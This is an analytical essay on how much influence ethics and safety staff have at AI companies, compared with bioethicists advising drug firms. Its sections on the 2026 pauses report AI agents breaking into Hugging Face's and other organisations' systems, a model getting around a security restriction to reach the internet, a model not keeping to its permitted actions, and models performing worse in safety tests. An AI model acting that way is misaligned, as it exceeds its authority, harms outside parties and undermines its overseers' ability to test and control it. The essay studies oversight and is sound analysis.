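Neither case fits any of the five forms of co-optation. There is no good evidence that Microsoft or Meta was punishing a team for its advice, and a dissolved team is of little use for display. Both companies seem to have decided that they no longer needed a separate team. For an ethics worker, losing the team this way may be a more ordinary danger than being corrupted. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

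Meta's decision to move ethics workers into product groups could have helped, since ethics workers often complained that product teams consulted them too late. Workers inside a product group hear about its plans earlier, but they also report to a boss whose main task is to release the product. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes made more difference.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, would blame competition for what has happened to these teams. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that an ethics office formally remains in place but loses its influence on decisions, for example because there is less time for reviews or because nobody can take its objections further. The term also describes what happened to Advanced Cell Technology's ethics board after Michael West lost control of the company.

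Frimpong's evidence about AI companies is much weaker. He studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents, which he coded alone. He chose the companies partly because they had already had controversies over governance, so he was bound to find controversy at all four, and he has no companies under less pressure to compare them with. He calls the departures of Gebru and Mitchell dismissals without giving either side's account. One of the two sources he cites on the misuse of Meta's generative AI dates from 2018, several years before Meta released its Llama models.

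Frimpong also reports that conflict at Microsoft is "less visible", and his case history doesn't mention the ethics and society team, which would have been his best example. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported on a recording of a meeting from autumn 2022, when Microsoft first cut the team. In it, an executive told employees that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The remark supports Frimpong's explanation better than most of what he cites, though it doesn't show that the team would have survived if Microsoft had been in less of a hurry.

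### Two departures from OpenAI

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she worked on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, believing it had no hidden agenda. She didn't object to advertising in itself, but she worried that earning money from it would tempt OpenAI to exploit what people had said, even if its first advertisements followed good rules. OpenAI said it would label advertisements clearly, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and not show people's conversations to advertisers.

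As far as we know, OpenAI didn't punish Hitzig or present her publicly as an ethicist. She says that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. If so, her remit may have narrowed, but we don't know what she was allowed to raise internally or who answered her. She is closer to the kind of member Laurie Zoloth said a company board needs, someone willing to leave and to air disagreements. Her case also shows how little this can achieve, since her resignation brought attention to the issue but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

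Chloé Bakalar's departure from OpenAI attracted much less attention. She had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist, before joining OpenAI as its AI ethics lead in August 2025. She left in July 2026, and the Financial Times first reported it the following month in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Someone familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. Fortune (2026) lists several other people who left OpenAI that summer, including its head of safety. Bakalar declined to comment, and without knowing why she left, we can't classify her departure as any form of co-optation.

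An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Bakalar and said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", because several research teams consider ethics while they build the models. This wasn't simply an excuse made after the fact, since Bakalar had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre.

This view has some merit, since the filters and fairness measures that Ahlawat's interviewees built into shared systems probably reached far more products than one ethicist could have reviewed. But spreading the responsibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone is exercising it. Siva gave a similar reason for never consulting the fairness team, which was that each team had its own standards. OpenAI could make its claim more convincing by saying which people in research have this duty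 and what they have changed. By Hickson's standard, a post that a company can leave empty without much trouble was never central. We would also expect the post not to be central if OpenAI's description of the research teams is accurate.

### Philosophers who write rules for a model

The Financial Times reports that AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers, partly because their systems are becoming more humanlike. One of the best known is Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its AI model, Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document it calls Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave and why. Askell is the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher at the company, wrote substantial parts. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Iason Gabriel works on which values AI systems should follow and on the ethics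 of AI assistants.

Askell's job is very different from a seat on Google's council. Anthropic says it uses the constitution to train Claude, so a philosopher who rewrites a paragraph of it may change the answers a great many people receive. She also doesn't need to persuade a product manager to act on a measurement. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, symbolic use doesn't describe her work well.

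The philosophers' effect is harder to determine, as was the effect of the principles that Tom Beauchamp helped write for Lilly's trials. Anthropic could test a passage of the constitution by training one version of a model with it and one without, then comparing their behaviour, but outsiders can't. Much of the document also describes a model that the company would want anyway, since an assistant is easier to sell if it is honest and refuses to help build weapons.

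The best evidence of influence would be a passage that cost Anthropic money. One candidate is the instruction that Claude not encourage people to rely on it or keep talking to it when this isn't in their interest. Such a rule would have been very expensive for James's employer, which depended on users' attention. It probably costs Anthropic less, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers.

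A more serious objection is that the philosophers' remit has been narrowed. Claude's constitution governs what the model does once it exists, but not how quickly Anthropic builds the next one, who may buy it or what they pay. The constitution acknowledges that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. That is candid for a company document, but it gives nobody the power to slow development. Unlike the bioethicists John Evans criticised, Askell and her colleagues do debate ends when they discuss what a good character is, but the document they are writing doesn't cover the decision to build the model.

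Selection probably also affects who takes the job. A philosopher who thinks no company should build such systems is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and Anthropic is unlikely to hire her to write for Claude. As with Advanced Cell Technology's board, the fact that good philosophers have taken the job is therefore little evidence that it should exist.

So whether "ethics washing" is a fair charge depends on what the critic means. If it means that the company's ethicists have no effect, it probably fails against Anthropic. A critic could also mean that Anthropic gets a reputation for caution from work that affects only part of what it does. That could be true even if every sentence of the constitution influences Claude, and judging it would require looking at Anthropic's other decisions. DeepMind is harder to assess, because Gabriel is best known for published research and it is hard to tell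 from outside how much of it reaches Google's models.

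## Have safety teams at AI companies been able to stop or delay a release?

Safety teams come closer to deciding whether a model is released than Anthropic's philosophers do, because a dangerous ability found in testing is an obvious reason to wait, while writing Claude's constitution doesn't give the philosophers a say in releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training or held models back in 2026. It is harder to establish whether safety staff forced these decisions or executives made them because something had already gone wrong.

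### From a test result to a decision

Many AI companies have published a safety framework, which lists the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them.

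OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model with "High" ability would make an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. One with "Critical" ability would create a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into many well-protected systems without human help. Suppose a new model turns out to be good at hacking:

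1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They have decided beforehand which scores would suggest that it has reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff report on the safeguards, such as monitoring users or restricting access. The advisory group judges whether these reduce the risk enough, and recommends releasing the model, testing further, or changing the conditions of release.
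4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches the Critical threshold. It had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would require, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

The advisory group has to use a lot of judgment, because the tests only approximate what a determined user could do with a model. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A company would naturally want this, but it makes it harder for a member to recommend against releasing the model at all.

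### Who can say no

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Executives appoint its members and chair, and can make decisions without it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published the day the framework came out, points out that OpenAI didn't identify the members. Like the advice of Lilly's Bioethics Committee, the group's advice isn't binding. But OpenAI's staff have to bring every important model to the group, while consulting Lilly's committee was voluntary for its researchers.

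OpenAI's board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee at first but left within a few months, so he no longer helps review his own decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government, will join. But the committee depends on the executives for much of its information, and there is no well-known case of it overruling them.

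Legislation hasn't much changed who decides whether OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and it covers smaller disasters than the company's Preparedness Framework does. It counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* promises that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes that decision.

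Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a similar report on each model. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. If both had to agree, the officer could block a release, which is more than OpenAI's advisory group can do. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but judging by how Amodei announced its latest delay, the company's leaders still make these decisions.

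Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives release decisions to internal committees, which in the February 2025 version included an AGI Safety Council. Under that version, a model that had reached one of the framework's danger levels could go on general release only after the appropriate committee accepted a written case that it was safe. The committees therefore had formal power to block a release, and no executive held that power alone. But Google didn't list the members, so outsiders can't tell how many are also responsible for getting products out.

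None of these documents gives the people who run the tests the power to block a release. They can write a report that is awkward to ignore, and Don Therasse at Lilly thought that was usually enough.

Staff at OpenAI have more authority over training than over releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas safety staff who oppose a release have to persuade the executives.

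### Rules a company can rewrite

Safety staff without a veto can still appeal to a written rule. Anthropic's first policy had an unusually strong one. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy to reinforce what had worked, fix what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent.

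The change is reasonable in that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and withdrawing a promise is better than leaving it in public and breaking it under pressure. But safety staff most need a rule requiring a pause when competitors are close. An Anthropic researcher who found the safeguards inadequate could once have cited that rule. Now she may also have to argue about how far ahead the company is, which the executives know more about than she does.

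OpenAI loosened its release rules in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so allowing high-risk models with precautions is a smaller change than it sounds.

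The exception for rivals matters more, because another company's actions could lead OpenAI to weaken a safeguard that its safety team had persuaded it to adopt. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, find that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

### Closed teams and resignations

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Carrier Management (2024) reports that OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 and moved some of its members to other groups. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing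 power.

Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided anything close to 20%. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to provide the full share in the first. Even so, researchers who can't get what their employer publicly promised them seem unlikely to persuade it to delay a release.

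Superalignment, however, researched future systems and didn't decide whether current ones were fit for release. Its closure is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what happens when a safety test goes badly.

OpenAI's Preparedness team monitored catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Senior staff in several teams now do the testing.

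In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training on safety grounds. It was acting on the kind of evidence that the team it was closing, which studied catastrophic risks, had existed to provide. Perhaps executives will act on test results whoever produces them, and losing the team matters less than it seems. But a separate team can insist on tests that nobody else has time for, and its head can complain when executives ignore the results. Someone who does the same testing inside a product or research group may find both harder.

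Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 made their worries public. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ...", as City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports. He said this of himself, the company and society at large, and he didn't name a release he had tried to stop. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon had quit before his shares in the company vested, warning that AI could kill all humans.

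Coxon's decision presumably cost him money, which makes it easier to believe he meant what he said. But neither resignation is strong evidence of who wins arguments over releases. People who fear AI may leave a company even if it usually takes their advice, because they think nobody should be building such systems so quickly. Staff who persuaded their managers to delay a release have less reason to write an open letter about it.

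### What set off the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

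OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is partly true, because the company was also worried about an unreleased model called Astra. But OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. Safety staff could have pointed this out before July, and perhaps did, but OpenAI stopped training to improve its monitoring only after a break-in at another company.

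The decision about Astra is better evidence that a test can lead to action. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The finding led to a restriction within days, roughly as the framework describes.

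But the restriction was milder than a reader of the framework might expect. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Yet it let work on Astra continue wherever that work met the new requirements. OpenAI could answer that those requirements were the safeguards it had promised to specify. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but in mid-August it was still working on the new version.

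On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company began releasing it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. The tests therefore seem to have changed what OpenAI released, and the conditions in which it trained the model, much more than they changed the release date.

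Anthropic's pause that summer also followed an incident. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model in training got around a security restriction on the 20th and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a November post by OpenAI. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something a model had already done.

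The same post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes how the company has since changed its procedures. It now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow releases. ITHome reports that OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Earlier, a team might have needed the cooperation of whoever ran the experiment to stop it.

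The best example of a finding stopping a release involves GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. This meets much of the standard I suggested for an ethicist's influence, because managers changed their plans after the tests, probably at considerable expense.

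The example is imperfect because businesses don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company had also stopped training only days earlier, and its executives must have been unusually willing to listen. We don't know whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing the model anyway, or whether the same test results would have stopped the release a year earlier.

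OpenAI has also suspended internal use of a long-horizon model, one that works for long stretches without supervision. This shows the company will sometimes restrict its own staff, but such a suspension doesn't necessarily delay a release to customers.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. If that is true, it is the clearest case of a company slowing down before anything went wrong, though Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down in September and would have looked foolish if his own company hadn't.

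A newsletter post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock-market listing documents, filed on 26 October. The writer concedes that there probably was some delay, because a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

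### What the delays cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI says that its new security standards have involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* summarises a later statement in which OpenAI said it went ahead with the September pause despite losing ground to competitors.

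Amodei argues that a six-week delay is long when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These employees had previously worked on making its models more capable. Anthropic may well give up more by moving them than by delaying, since they could have produced a great deal in the meantime.

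Tech Trenches reports that an earlier, longer delay held back Anthropic's model Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Unlike a training pause, this delay affected a finished model that people could have been paying for.

These costs make it hard to dismiss the pauses as symbolic, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have formed another committee. But most pauses with a known cause followed an incident, when executives had their own reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators. A safety team with real power would sometimes secure a pause before an incident. The best candidates are GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay, though both came after a summer of incidents had made caution easier to defend.

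Frimpong expects the influence of ethics staff to rise and fall with public scrutiny, leaders' priorities and competition. His case studies were weak, but this idea fits OpenAI's record fairly well. The company closed one safety team in 2024, loosened its rules in 2025, and stopped training its best models twice in 2026. Executives didn't need to give safety staff more formal power to stop the training, and they can become less cautious again without reducing that power.

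### Why the companies' own ratings can't settle the matter

OpenAI's published risk ratings for its major models are limited evidence for judging its safety staff, because the company itself chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. A low rating may mean that the model is harmless or that the tests missed something. OpenAI says it is still studying a model's tendency to perform worse in safety tests than in real use.

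A severe rating is more believable than a mild one because it obliges the company to do extra work. But it can also be good advertising. When OpenAI says that a model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, it is warning the public and also telling banks and governments that the product is powerful, so we can't assume that every severe rating was a victory for the safety team.

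Even an accurate rating wouldn't show who had power over the release. Suppose OpenAI rates a model High, adds safeguards and releases it. The advisory group may have been satisfied with the safeguards, or it may have asked for another month of testing and been overruled. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the decision to release, with redactions if necessary, but not the group's recommendation, so readers could see the same rating and much the same explanation in both cases.

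A dated list of what the advisory group recommended and what the executives then did would be useful. If the executives had always followed its advice, we would still want to know whether the group ever recommended anything they disliked. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on a model's capability level, so they can find out some of this and could tell when executives had disregarded that recommendation. Outsiders mostly have to wait for an employee to tell them, unless the company lets in independent evaluators.

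### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees put pressure on AI companies with a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike Sharma and Coxon, they did this while still in their jobs. An employee who resigns can speak more freely but gives up the chance to influence the next decision. A joint letter spreads some of the risk that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell bore almost alone at Google.

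The letter is good evidence against the version of the co-optation story in which people who join an AI company gradually stop objecting to what it does, since at least some of them were still willing to object in public. It is weaker evidence that they had influence. People who can get what they want inside a company don't usually need to write to the public, and a company can tolerate a critical letter as easily as Lilly's researchers could disregard a committee's advice.

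The executives did start using similar language. In August OpenAI wrote about "pacing model development", and in September Amodei called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". His staff may have persuaded him, or they may have supported something he already wanted to do. His proposals depended on other companies and governments, so even a chief executive who agreed with the letter could carry out only part of them alone.

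## Which safeguards kept ethicists independent, and do AI companies have them?

An executive at an AI company can take a safety team's advice this year and ignore it next year. Drug companies were just as free to ignore their bioethicists. Since the 1990s, people have tried several ways to make ethicists less dependent on the goodwill of whoever pays them. AI companies have close counterparts to some of these safeguards but almost no equivalent to others.

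### Rules that consultants wrote for themselves

After the press began covering bioethicists' fees from companies in 2001, two American professional societies set up a task force of ten bioethicists, led by Baruch Brody, to write guidelines for consultants. The *Hastings Center Report* published their conclusions as *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002), but neither society endorsed them.

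Carl Elliott attacked the guidelines in the London Review of Books. By his account, they approved of paid consulting without qualification, and even of bioethicists advertising their services. According to the guidelines, drug and biotech companies needed to become more "ethically conscious" but lacked the "internal resources" to do so alone. Elliott remarked that one could say the same of the Mafia. He also pointed out that the presidents of the two societies had been working for biotech companies, one for Geron and the other for DNA Sciences.

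Eight of the ten authors had done the kind of consulting the guidelines covered. They disclosed this but said they "felt no need" to name the companies or the sums. The journal's policy, adopted only after the complaints about David Healy's court work, called for complete disclosure. This was an early chance to apply it, but the journal published the guidelines anyway.

In *Who Will Watch the Watchers?* (Youngner and Arnold, 2002), a commentary printed alongside the guidelines, two other bioethicists called them a "how to" manual for a new guild that wanted to promote what it already did. They asked whether each guideline author had worked for one company or ten, for hundreds of dollars or tens of thousands, and whether any held stock options. Without the answers, readers couldn't judge how much the guideline authors had at stake.

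Youngner and Arnold were right about disclosure. Laurie Zoloth, one of the guidelines' ten authors, more or less agreed, saying in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that it was "extremely important to disclose who you consult for". Youngner and Arnold's complaint about consultants writing their own rules is a little weaker, because doctors and lawyers also write their own codes, and someone who has sat in company meetings knows which requests are hard to refuse. They also objected that the ten authors assumed without discussion that this work was a good thing. But *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* quotes what seems to be a passage from the guidelines about critics' unease at ethicists "serving clients whose primary interest is profit-maximizing", so the authors at least knew of the objection.

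The larger problem was that nobody enforced any safeguards. In June 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group that takes no company money, checked the websites of 89 bioethics organisations. Only one, Arthur Caplan's centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had posted a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest. The centre was then writing a code of ethics for agricultural biotechnology with money from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Of 53 bioethics journals, two had published disclosure rules. In 2006, Rasmussen wrote that bioethicists still hadn't agreed whether company consulting was permissible or what standards it should meet.

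The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, one of the two societies behind the task force, did eventually adopt a code, but only for health care consultants. According to Yarmolinsky (2016), in *Ethics for Ethicists?*, the society formed a committee in 2005 to write a code for all bioethicists, then formed another in 2009 that dealt only with these consultants. Under the 2014 code, they should avoid conflicts of interest, disclose them or step aside, but it doesn't specify who will enforce this. Yarmolinsky gives the example of an intensive-care unit director who also gives ethics advice, in a case where the hospital wants shorter stays and a patient needs a longer one. She calls the hospital's role "the elephant in the room". Bioethicists who consulted for companies were in much the same position and had no code.

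AI staff aren't much better off. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code that requires members to avoid harm, and it can expel members who break the code. But nobody needs to be a member to train or test a model. A safety researcher is more likely to cite her company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

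### Five per cent of the genome budget

Ethicists whose income comes from a fixed share of public money don't have to please a company. The best-known programme of this kind began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. In October 1988 James Watson, who ran the American health agency's part of the project, told a press conference that he would spend some of the budget on studying the project's effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and that Congress made "not less than 5 percent" a legal requirement in 1993. The paper puts spending at $1.57 million in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020, when the genome institute's whole budget for outside research was $430 million. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early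 career researchers* calls the programme the largest investment in bioethics research up to that time.

Watson's reasons seem to have been partly defensive. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor, reported him saying more bluntly that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews later fell out with the project's leadership, so she isn't a neutral witness, but the first quote makes her account easier to believe.

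The programme gave grants to academics and had a working group that steered the grants and tried to shape policy. The working group set up task forces on privacy and insurance, and in 1995 its members elected Andrews chair. Early the next year Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February 1996, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. She also said Collins had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without consulting it. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed some limits because it was "not a free-standing commission".

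Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, the project's other sponsor, then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers thought the working group's mandate was too broad for one body. They recommended replacing the group with a committee to coordinate grants and giving the policy questions to a new committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

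The law had set how much money ethicists would get, but it didn't protect the one body in the programme that could use their work to embarrass the project. That body ended about a year after its chair quarrelled with the man who controlled its budget, while the grants to ethicists continued and grew.

Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations of this without choosing between them. Collins may have used the review to get rid of a group whose agenda differed from his, or the group's policy work may simply have moved to new committees, some of them better placed to do it. The timing somewhat supports the first interpretation, though the reviewers' argument is reasonable whatever Collins wanted. The three authors work at a centre that the programme funds, which may explain their tact, but they do conclude that agencies outside the National Institutes of Health should make national science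 policy.

The grants probably achieved something. Dolan and colleagues credit the research with contributing to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against patents on natural genes. They also report that some bioethicists feared the money would make colleagues feel indebted to the project, or turn their attention "downstream" to its applications. The official call for proposals in 1990 lends this some support, since its nine topics included insurance, privacy, counselling and the history of eugenics, but not whether to sequence the genome at all. Troy Duster, the sociologist who took over from Andrews for a time, found the 5% itself absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

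No law reserves a share of an AI company's spending for its critics. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, four times the genome programme's share, but the team had no way to claim it. Some governments pay for outside work. Britain's AI Security Institute employs people to test the most advanced models. A company can't cut their salaries, but it can refuse to let them test a model early, because that access is voluntary.

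Under a rule like the one of 1993, a company that spent $10 billion a year on research would have to set aside 5%, or $500 million, about 23 times what the genome programme spent in 2020. Someone independent of the company would have to hand out the money, or anyone in a role like Lori Andrews's would have the same problem she did.

### The New York panel that advises Johnson & Johnson

Dying patients sometimes ask a company for a drug that regulators haven't approved. Arthur Caplan, by then at New York University, discussed these requests in an interview with Asher Mullard. The Food and Drug Administration had received 1,262 requests the previous year, and companies usually decided ad hoc which to support. A social media campaign or a personal connection could sway the decision.

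In May 2015 Johnson & Johnson asked Caplan's department for a fairer method, and the department set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee. Caplan, who was one of the ten authors of the 2002 guidelines, became its chairman. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* describes the arrangement:

- The ten members were doctors, bioethicists and patient representatives from several countries. The committee met weekly, and three members voted on each week's requests.
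- Johnson & Johnson paid the university to organise and staff the committee. Caplan and his deputy weren't paid for their roles and didn't vote.
- The committee sent its advice to Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug company, which could still grant or refuse any request.
- The university treated the work as research, so members were free to lecture and publish about it.

The university also chose the members of Johnson & Johnson's board, according to *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and colleagues, 2018). This board was better designed than any of the company boards that Brian studied. Johnson & Johnson announced it in a press release, whereas SmithKline Beecham's executives picked their own ethicists and kept their board secret.

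The first drug was daratumumab, a cancer treatment. The committee considered how ill each patient was and how likely the drug was to help, its organisers explain in BMJ's *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018). It didn't serve patients in the order they applied, because that would have favoured people with well-informed doctors. By 2018, four such committees were advising Janssen on many of its experimental drugs, according to the same post.

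The committee's influence is harder to judge. NYU's description doesn't give the number of requests or how often Janssen rejected the advice. The fullest accounts also come from people who ran or funded the committee. One is *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, a retrospective by company and university authors, including MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan. NYU says an external third party judged the pilot a success, which is more reassuring, but it isn't clear what the pilot succeeded at.

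Some ethicists questioned Johnson & Johnson's motives from the start, according to BioSpace's *Johnson & Johnson Taps Ethicists to Weigh Compassionate Use Requests*. A company looks less heartless for refusing a dying patient if outside experts recommended the refusal. But patients without connections also benefit from the arrangement, so a selfish motive wouldn't make it bad.

It probably helped that following the advice required little sacrifice from Janssen. Experimental drugs are usually scarce, so the committee was mostly choosing among patients for a supply that Janssen had already decided on. Janssen did take some risk. Scientific American's *Fairer Way to Distribute Last-Ditch Drugs Gets Real-World Trial* reports that companies worry that the death of a patient taking an unapproved drug will count against the drug with regulators. That risk is still small compared with the loss from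 abandoning the drug. We don't know whether a company would take a similar committee's advice on whether to sell a product, and Johnson & Johnson hasn't asked this committee for such advice. The committee now advises on other questions about early access "at the company's request".

### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor

The closest AI equivalent of this committee is an outside evaluator working under contract. In a September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators from outside organisations work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

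An evaluator embedded in an AI company should learn much more than one who gets a finished model for a week. Advanced Cell Technology's board members were useful while they heard about experiments in advance, and much less useful once they were reading manuscripts. But evaluators who share an office and eat lunch with the staff may come to see things as the staff do. In the auditing experiments, professionals became more lenient when they only imagined that a company had hired them.

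Since both promises are voluntary, each company can presumably choose its evaluators and decide what to do if it dislikes them. Whether the company can end the arrangement without explaining why matters more than who pays for the evaluators' time. A contract could fix this if it ran for several years, let evaluators publish without permission, and required the company to announce any early termination. NYU's panel could publish without permission.

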